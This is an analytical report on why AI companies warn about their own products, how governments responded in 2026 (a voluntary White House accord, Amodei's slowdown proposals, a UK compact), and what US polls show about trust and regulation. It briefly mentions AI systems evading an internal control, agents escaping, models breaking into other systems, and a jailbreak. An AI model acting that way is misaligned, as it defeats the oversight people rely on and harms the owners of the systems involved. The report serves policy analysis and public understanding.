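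Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He said this would need government help because some forms of coordination were legally difficult. Competition law, for example, can punish rivals who agree to hold back their products. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments and work out how to verify it.

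Altman and Elon Musk supported slowing down, and Vance said the companies were begging for regulation. Industry opposition had helped to defeat SB 1047 and shrink the June order. With three of the best-known people in AI now broadly favouring restraint, it should have been easier to pass a law.

Trump chose a voluntary pledge instead. On September 29, company leaders signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had been involved in the events of the spring and summer, were not among them.

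The accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
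3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from the people running and checking the controls, and to make sure that problems are fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories already had several of these practices in place. OpenAI, for instance, had internal controls, but the model behind the Hugging Face attack had got around one of them.

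Incidents seem to have influenced the accord more than essays did. Its passage about models breaking into other systems followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic alone had reported four cases. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord's four layers omit Amodei's central request, a limit on the pace of progress. The third layer resembles his call for outside evaluators, although a periodic audit could satisfy that layer.

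The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Trump told reporters he was also considering a ten-person committee on AI safety.

### New proposals in Washington, Brussels and London

On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. His June proposal, which was similar to aviation safety rules, had included testing and a power to block releases but no limit on how fast a company could develop its models. The November proposal remains an outline by one company's chief executive and has no legal force.

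European officials already had the AI Act when they questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches and planned formal investigations. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the American hearings, so the warnings that followed can't explain why it exists. They may have influenced its duties for general-purpose models, which negotiators settled during 2023, when the technology and the warnings were both in the news.

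British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, also speaking on November 30, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed another voluntary international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to promote it while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

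### Claims, incidents and tests as causes

| What came first | What the government did | Legal force over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and testimony in 2023, after ChatGPT's success | Biden's executive order | Duty to report, revoked after less than 15 months |
| The same warnings, taken up by campaigners | California passed SB 1047 | None, because of the veto |
| Anthropic's claims about Mythos, largely confirmed by tests | Trump's executive order of June 2026 | None |
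| Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Export controls on two models | Binding for 18 days |
| Hugging Face attack, seven weeks after a draft bill | Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act | None unless it passes |
| Several breaches, and Amodei's call to slow down | White House accord | None |
| The same breaches | European information requests and planned investigations | Binding, under a law passed earlier |

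Claims got officials' attention in most of these cases, but they seldom determined what officials did next. The same administration responded to Mythos first with a voluntary framework and then, ten days later, after a call from Amazon, with a worldwide restriction, though the technology had changed very little. The jailbreak case is the clearest sign that an alarming claim can lead to a binding rule even when it goes beyond the evidence. Neither the headlines about GPT-2 nor the letter about Q* led to a law.

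Incidents were harder to dispute than claims, since nobody seriously doubted that they had happened, but they did not reliably lead to stronger rules. After the same set of breaches, European officials could demand documents under threat of a fine, while the American president collected signatures. The two governments had much the same facts, but they differed in whether they had a suitable law ready and whether their leaders wanted one. Trump had opposed new AI rules even before the breaches.

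Independent tests did not prompt any of these actions, partly because testing takes weeks and officials sometimes decided within a day. The tests were more useful for judging claims others had made. The British results gave officials good reason to take Mythos seriously, and CAISI's work helped the government lift the export controls. If officials had asked CAISI to compare Fable 5 with older models before sending the letter, they might never have sent it.

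These cases are few, nearly all come from one country, and most happened under one president who disliked regulation. They also leave out the many warnings that no government acted on, so they make alarming claims look more effective than they are.

In the United States, alarm about AI has led mainly to executive actions and voluntary promises. Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced models. The binding laws come from California, New York and Illinois, where legislators worked through successive drafts. No single claim or accident explains any of them, though warnings from AI companies helped put the subject on legislators' agenda. Anthropic supported all three laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were already law when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

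## Why AI companies warn about their own products

AI executives regularly tell the public that their products might kill everyone, which few other companies do. People have offered four main explanations. The warnings may advertise the product, distract from harm it already causes, help the company win rules that burden its rivals, or express real concern. Several of these can be true at once, and what fits Anthropic may not fit Google. But the explanations lead to different expectations about how a company will behave.

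| Explanation | How the company should behave if this is right |
|---|---|
| Advertising | It warns most around launches and share sales, and stops if the warnings put buyers off |
| Distraction | It talks about future dangers and says little about harm its products already cause |
| Burdening rivals | It supports rules that cost competitors more than itself, and opposes the rest |
| Sincere concern | It says the same things in private, keeps warning when this is costly, and accepts limits on itself |

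### Advertising

Warning that an AI might outwit humanity also promotes it, because a system that capable could presumably handle routine business tasks. Critics call this "doom marketing". As Barrett explains in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), they think executives exaggerate both the good and the harm the technology can do to attract investors and impress customers.

The timing of the warnings in 2026 made some people suspicious. On September 11 Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, accused AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" over the previous month. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation of several trillion dollars, which would make many worried employees very rich. He also doubted that AI companies had a sustainable business, because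 they were competing fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models.

Anthropic's shares went on sale in November at $83 and soon fell into the $70s. They reached $107 on November 30 as the encryption rumour spread, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (2026). Three days later they hit a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

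These prices are weaker evidence for the advertising explanation than they look. The shares fell at first despite months of dire warnings, although a scandal at Nvidia and a wider sell-off were probably bigger causes. They recovered when investors heard that Anthropic might have made a discovery, so investors may have been responding to its apparent skill rather than to the danger. Companies that sell cybersecurity gained as well. Michael Parekh (2026), in *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic*, notes that shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose 14% on December 3.

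The September warnings also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, which gave worried executives a reason to speak whether or not they had shares to sell. Stoller's word "engineered" implies a plan, which he inferred mostly from the timing.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that the warnings seem to be bad publicity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes AI companies as "in full panic" because they fear the public dislikes AI and hates data centres. An advertiser in that position would normally change the message. A company can also look powerful without talking about extinction. Google advertises its models with test scores, and Nvidia has sold enormous numbers of chips while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised "doomer" talk.

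Investors and customers may still reward what the wider public dislikes. Advertising can therefore help explain the tone of some warnings, particularly those in launch material, but not why only some successful AI companies issue them.

### Criti-hype

Critics can help advertise a company's technology by repeating inflated claims about it. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for such criticism. Vice applied the term in a podcast about AI, noting that alarming stories about a technology often come from people who are selling it. LeCun (2023) recommended Vinsel's essay, describing criti-hype as writing that exaggerates the harm a technology might do and draws on its promoters' boasts.

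Suppose a company says its software can change how anyone votes, and an alarmed critic writes a book about the threat to democracy. The critic has accepted the company's claim that the software works, so the book could help the company sell it. A more useful critic would check whether the software changes any votes.

Criti-hype helps explain how a panic can grow without anyone at a company planning it. Journalists get more readers with frightening claims than with dull ones, and campaigners get more donations, so neither group has much reason to ask whether the company exaggerated.

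However, the term only fits if the original claim was inflated, and someone has to check that separately. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own test and reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. People who sell AI can also have reasons to play down its dangers. LeCun worked at Meta when he praised the essay, and Alexander notes that he now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

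### Distraction from present harms

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies found a new method, which is to direct attention to harms that haven't happened yet.

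Kayser-Bril's main example is from 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed stopped work. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act and discussing present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept repeating it than that they planned it in a secret meeting.

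The linguist Emily Bender similarly thinks the warnings distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)).

The AI Act does not fit this argument well. Negotiators kept its rules on sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. If the companies hoped to avoid regulation by talking of catastrophe, they failed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on sensitive uses while leaving the newer duties in place, which is closer to what Kayser-Bril describes. But its stated reasons were late technical standards and the cost to business, and the proposal came two years after von der Leyen's speech.

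The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read about AI as a threat to humanity. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured opinions right after reading, so they can't rule out a slower effect on which subjects newspapers cover and legislators take up.

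AI companies do report some present harms. Barrett mentions that in September 2026 Anthropic described how criminals and state-backed groups had used its models in attempts to design bombs and deadly pathogens. But Anthropic presented other people as the wrongdoers, and AI companies volunteer much less about copyright, energy use or the pay of people who label their data. The distraction explanation fits their choice of subjects fairly well, but it has less support as an explanation of how their warnings affected the law.

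### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture means regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. They might do this by making the rules expensive to follow. Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year for tests, audits and lawyers. This is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion, so the larger company might welcome the law despite the cost.

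American legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. The cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 and the revenue thresholds in the later state laws would spare start-ups most of the burden. A large company might still gain an advantage over mid-sized rivals, or over developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can't control what people do with them.

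Capture can also mean weakening rules. A company that faces strict laws in several states may ask Congress for pre-emption, a national law that overrides them, and then lobby to make that law mild. Talk of danger can also help the company's case, because it makes a single national standard sound urgent.

The companies' records differ a good deal.

**OpenAI** has been the least consistent. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. In May 2025, with President Trump in office, Altman told senators that requiring government approval for new models would be "disastrous". OpenAI did not endorse California's SB 53 and asked the state to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead, but it welcomed New York's RAISE Act that December. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that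 OpenAI's top strategist was promoting a state-by-state approach he called "reverse federalism", while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign group that wanted Congress to override the states.

Anthropic has supported binding rules more steadily. It asked for changes to SB 1047, including liability after harm occurs instead of penalties beforehand. After legislators made many of the changes, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The company then endorsed SB 53 and supported the RAISE Act. In 2025, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

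**Google and Nvidia** have lobbied for pre-emption. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense to meet executives and lobbyists from both companies and several others. Some of the aides worked for members who were helping write federal AI policy.

**Musk**, who owns xAI, said in 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, although it would have applied to his own company.

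Election spending follows the same pattern as the lobbying. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, opposes most state regulation and got much of its money from Brockman and OpenAI investors. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger rules and received $20 million from Anthropic for its advocacy arm. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found that groups on both sides were spending on state races as well as on Congress.

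In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) tracked the two networks' spending for the news site The Intercept. The networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, they spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress. He lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

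After that the groups became more cautious. They put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Despite the groups' caution, most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Voters may have cared little about AI in those races, since Republicans did badly across the country.

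Much of the money the AI industry spent on influencing regulation went toward stopping it. If companies were warning of danger to win rules against their rivals, they should have spent that money on getting rules. Brockman and the investors are not OpenAI, and companies can disagree with their executives. Even so, someone who hears OpenAI ask for regulation can reasonably give some weight to what its president funds.

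Anthropic is the better target for the accusation of regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that it was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more carefully. He believes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is sincere, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit the company because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits it already has. A few weeks later, someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had written. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that the leak put the company on the defensive.

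A company that believes in outside testing will both adopt it and recommend it, so the overlap Karpf noticed could reflect either regulatory capture or sincere belief. It would be more revealing if Anthropic supported a rule that burdened it more than its competitors. Its proposal for fines linked to global revenue comes close, although Congress has shown no sign of adopting it. A speed limit is harder to interpret because it would bind whoever is ahead but might also stop the others from catching up.

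### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His posts had over 100 million views within days.

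Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers chose moderate words for the press but expressed more fear among themselves. This was his most useful evidence, because if the warnings were advertising, the speakers should sound more afraid in public than in private.

Leaving also cost him money. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received his shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds that he still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of recklessness too.

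Others at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). A company about to sell shares seems to have little reason to want a senior scientist to tell the public that it had no plan.

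Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make it do so later. He also thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had. That fits the two companies' records on legislation, although one employee's impression can't establish what thousands of colleagues believe.

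### Alexander's reply to the cynics

In October the blogger Scott Alexander argued that stories about advertising, distraction and regulatory capture were all "clearly false". He gave three reasons.

Alexander first argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. Besides the 2024 survey of AI researchers, he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Alexander also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

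These examples show that the companies did not invent the fear, though they could still exploit it. Showing that outsiders are equally worried would require comparing the survey answers of company employees with those of everyone else, and Alexander gives no such comparison.

Alexander also argues that AI executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a discussion about the risk of superintelligence. The transcript is 62 pages long. As an OpenAI employee in 2017, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI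 could raise more money and win.

This is strong evidence about Amodei. His proposals of September 2026 closely resemble what he wanted nine years earlier, so he can't have made them up for the share sale. The argument is weaker for Altman. He wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. But Musk, who helped fund OpenAI, later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had used Musk's fear of AI to win his support. If Musk is right, Altman had something to gain from warnings even then.

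A long-held belief doesn't fully explain why someone issues a warning at a particular time. A person may have feared AI since 2013 and still choose to say so when it is most useful.

Finally, Alexander says the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's experience in June supports him, because its warnings about Mythos helped bring about the export controls on its own models. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a warning that annoys officials may still please investors, so his argument makes a deliberate plot less likely without ruling it out.

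Together, his reasons make it very hard to believe that Amodei or Anthropic's safety researchers are pretending. But they barely answer Karpf's criticism, because Karpf never said anyone was pretending. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar situation in 1983. Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the laws removed their legal competition. An AI executive can have both kinds of motive, and may not know which one determines their choice between two versions of a rule.

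### Why the leaders do not slow down alone

Barrett thinks that if Amodei believes AI is advancing too fast, he should slow down his own company. He complains that Altman and Amodei talk as if they were only watching a danger that someone else should prevent. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, made the same point in a *New York Times* essay in December 2026. She wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could control the pace of frontier AI themselves because they are the ones developing it.

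In his resignation posts, Coxon gave the usual explanation, which is that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they think they have to build advanced AI first despite the risk. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the danger may grow. On this view, it makes sense for a worried executive to race while asking for a law that slows everyone.

But an executive who only wanted to win would make the same argument. The argument is also limited, because a company that is three months ahead can wait almost three months without losing its lead, and a very worried company should be willing to pause for some of that time. Parekh reports that Anthropic slowed down for six weeks while asking for a law that would require everyone to slow down for 60 to 90 days. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. Barrett and Tufekci are therefore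 right that the companies could act alone, but Anthropic and OpenAI had briefly begun to do so.

Karpf suggests another test of how worried Amodei was, arguing that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Postponing the share sale would not have directly given any rival a better model. Anthropic might reply that it needed the money for computing power to keep up with rivals. That may be true, but the same argument could excuse any profitable decision, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the person making it is worried. Altman said in September that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public just then, although investors' doubts about its growth gave him a commercial reason to wait.

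### Profiting from a panic nobody planned

Tufekci's argument is harder to answer than the others because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. She describes a cycle in which people panic and the leading companies call for limits on the pace of AI. She saw it after OpenAI's agents escaped in July, after a series of outages in November that turned out to involve old, fragile software, and during the encryption rumour. She thinks the limits these companies propose would hurt their competitors without making the world safer.

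She says she can't prove the companies cause these panics, "but they sure do profit from them." A company that profits from a panic can leave the public misinformed just by being slow to correct a rumour someone else started. This can happen even if nobody at the company is dishonest or notices that the false story is raising the share price.

The encryption rumour fits this description well, even though Anthropic had respectable reasons for keeping quiet. The July attack fits less well, because OpenAI disclosed it and the attack led to questions from European regulators and a pause in the company's own work. To show that panics generally make AI companies money, someone would also have to count the ones that lost them money.

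Tufekci also says that the companies stressed existential risk under President Biden and switched to business themes under President Trump, and she expects them to adjust again for the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027. Altman's record closely matches the shift she describes, but Anthropic's doesn't, since it kept asking for regulation under an administration that resented it. Every lobbyist adapts to a new audience, so a change of tone in January would mean much less than a change in which laws a company supports.

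Her remedies are safety standards, legal liability, audits and real access for independent researchers. Amodei has also asked for several of these. Liability is especially relevant to judging motives because a small competitor would pay nothing unless its model hurt somebody, so a company that wanted rules mainly to burden its rivals would gain little from it.

### Motive and truth

Some sceptics accept that AI insiders are frightened but think they are wrong. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, compares them to people who lock themselves in a bathroom and tell ghost stories until they terrify themselves. He thinks this explains how a company can hire a sales team while worrying that its product will end humanity. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls the industry's leaders sincere and well-intentioned, but also "zealous ideologues" who treat every incident as confirmation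 of their views.

If Doctorow and Sharp are right, Alexander's whole argument could be correct and the warnings still false. The warnings could also be true even if Alexander is wrong, so a warning that benefits the company is still worth checking. Anthropic, for example, stood to gain from its claims about Mythos, and the main one held up when the AI Security Institute tested the model.

A company's motives matter most when nobody else can check its claims. If it describes an unreleased model without publishing evidence, outsiders have only its word, which is less reliable if the company has a reason to exaggerate. Once independent testers have examined the model, knowing the company's motives helps very little in judging its claims.

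The same standard applies to people who dismiss the warnings. Sharp writes that "some people are just crazy", which is about the speakers and has no bearing on what AI can do. He argues better elsewhere in the essay, where he points out that launching nuclear weapons requires several people to act, and that many banks keep backup records on systems with no internet connection, so an AI that broke into their main networks could not easily erase everything. An engineer could check both claims without knowing what anyone at Anthropic believes.

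## What the public believes about the companies' motives

Someone can believe AI is dangerous without believing AI companies are honest about it. They can think the companies exaggerate without thinking money is the reason, since engineers may also exaggerate out of fear. They can want strict regulation because of deepfakes or lost jobs while finding talk of extinction absurd. Journalists and campaigners often use a poll about one of these beliefs as evidence of another.

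American pollsters have asked a great deal about danger and regulation, less about what drives the companies, and very little about exaggeration.

### How dangerous people think AI is

More Americans see AI negatively than positively, however pollsters word the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. He left out polls of people who volunteered for an online panel, because these can give very inaccurate results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

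Poll results still vary with the wording of the question. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in March to choose between more harm and more good, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. Many respondents were probably thinking about work, since seven in ten also expected AI to reduce jobs.

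In September the Quinnipiac University Poll asked a question closer to the companies' warnings: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In the published results, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. But people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely, such as a plane crash, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern.

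Percentages are lower when polls ask how likely such a catastrophe is. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a poll for the news outlet Politico that month, in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters polled in late May and early June, before the Hugging Face attack, thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so a legislator who ignores their fear may lose few votes.

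The alarming news of 2026 doesn't seem to have made many more people worried about AI in general. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, 64% said much the same in a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC (AP-NORC) (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Mythos leak, the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down all happened between these polls.

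The close match is partly luck, because the questions differed and 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". Quinnipiac's figures are a better guide because it repeated its question about harm and good, finding that 55% expected more harm than good in March and 53% in September. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in spring 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. The warnings may still have changed what people are afraid of, which these questions don't measure.

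### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

For Politico's poll, the London firm Public First asked people why AI leaders say their technology could kill everyone. About half thought the leaders genuinely believed it, and 26% thought it was marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The rest gave neither answer. The firm ran the poll online from September 13 to 15, within a week of Coxon's resignation and just after Amodei's essay, when sincere-looking warnings were in the news.

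People who answered that AI leaders are sincere may still think they are wrong, so the answers don't fully support the conclusion of *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying". Cory Doctorow, for example, thinks AI insiders have terrified themselves with ghost stories, so he would have to answer that they are sincere. Some people outside the 26% who said marketing may therefore also think the warnings are exaggerated. Neither answer suits someone who suspects executives of wanting rules that burden their rivals, or who thinks an executive can be frightened and selling something at the same time.

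No major survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a question about whether AI companies overstate what their models can do. Claims that the public sees through the hype, or has been fooled by it, are therefore guesses.

People can also think the leaders of AI companies are sincere without trusting them. Two weeks after Politico's poll, Quinnipiac reported that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", and only 24% had some or a lot. If about half of Americans think the leaders' warnings are sincere, then roughly a quarter or more must think so without trusting the leaders. This is a reasonable position, and close to that of Coxon, who thought that his former colleagues' fear was real and that they were gambling with people's lives anyway.

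Opinions of particular executives may be weaker than these numbers suggest. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, published a poll in January in which 44% of respondents had no opinion of Sam Altman, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg. Many people asked about "AI leaders" may be answering about technology billionaires in general.

### What people think the companies want

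In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked Americans about four possible reasons why AI companies were encouraging the use of AI. Respondents could say yes to any number of them.

| Suggested reason | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Replace human workers | 78% | 83% | 71% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 70% | 79% |
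| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 76% |

Many people thought the companies had both selfish and public-spirited aims. Since 78% named power as a motive and 71% named science, at least 49% must have named both. A journalist could use the same poll to report either that Americans think AI companies want power or that Americans think they want to cure diseases.

The list left out making money. CBS also asked why companies promote AI, but this is a different question from why they warn about it, because a person who thinks a company sells chatbots for profit may still think its warnings are honest.

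Other surveys suggest that few people think the AI industry acts in their interests. In a March Quinnipiac poll cited in OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, only 5% said that people and organisations representing their interests were leading AI development. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Gallup and Bentley University finding that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. That figure covers all businesses that use AI, so a respondent may have been thinking of a bank's chatbot rather than OpenAI's unreleased models.

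### Support for regulation

Most voters in both parties support government action on AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said too little, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said that dealing with AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

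Questions that mention a trade-off are more informative, because almost everyone likes safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. Quinnipiac found in September that 91% thought "guardrails" for AI were important, but that word could mean nearly anything. When it asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed down AI development, 86% were in favour and 9% against. "Independent" is also vague, so supporters could have expected the standards to be written by a government agency, a professional body or the kind of outside auditor that the companies accepted in the White House accord.

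Support for slowing down depends heavily on the options people are given. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI because it was already "good enough", which 48% preferred, and continuing, which 31% preferred. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted development to slow but not stop. Politico's 48% therefore probably includes many people who would have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

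Campaign groups sometimes ask more leading questions. In September 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance" by developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users, and 63% said yes and 17% said no (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. Someone who expects companies to use good safeguards could agree with that, so the result is poor evidence of how many people expect disaster.

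People who want regulation don't necessarily trust those who would write it. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds doubted government policy would do so.

The closest recent poll question to self-regulation came from Fox News, which asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of the states with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. Opponents of regulation could cite the industry's lead over Congress, while supporters could cite the combined 61% who chose some part of government. Because respondents had to choose one overseer, the poll doesn't show how many would trust the industry to regulate itself without outside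 oversight. An older poll came closer to measuring that trust. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

The surveys also differ in whom they reached and when:

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, harm and good | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults, by telephone | Roser |
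| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 adults | Roser |
| CBS News and YouGov | May 13–15 | 2,064 adults | CBS News |
| The Argument, a magazine | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Jain |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adults | Roser |
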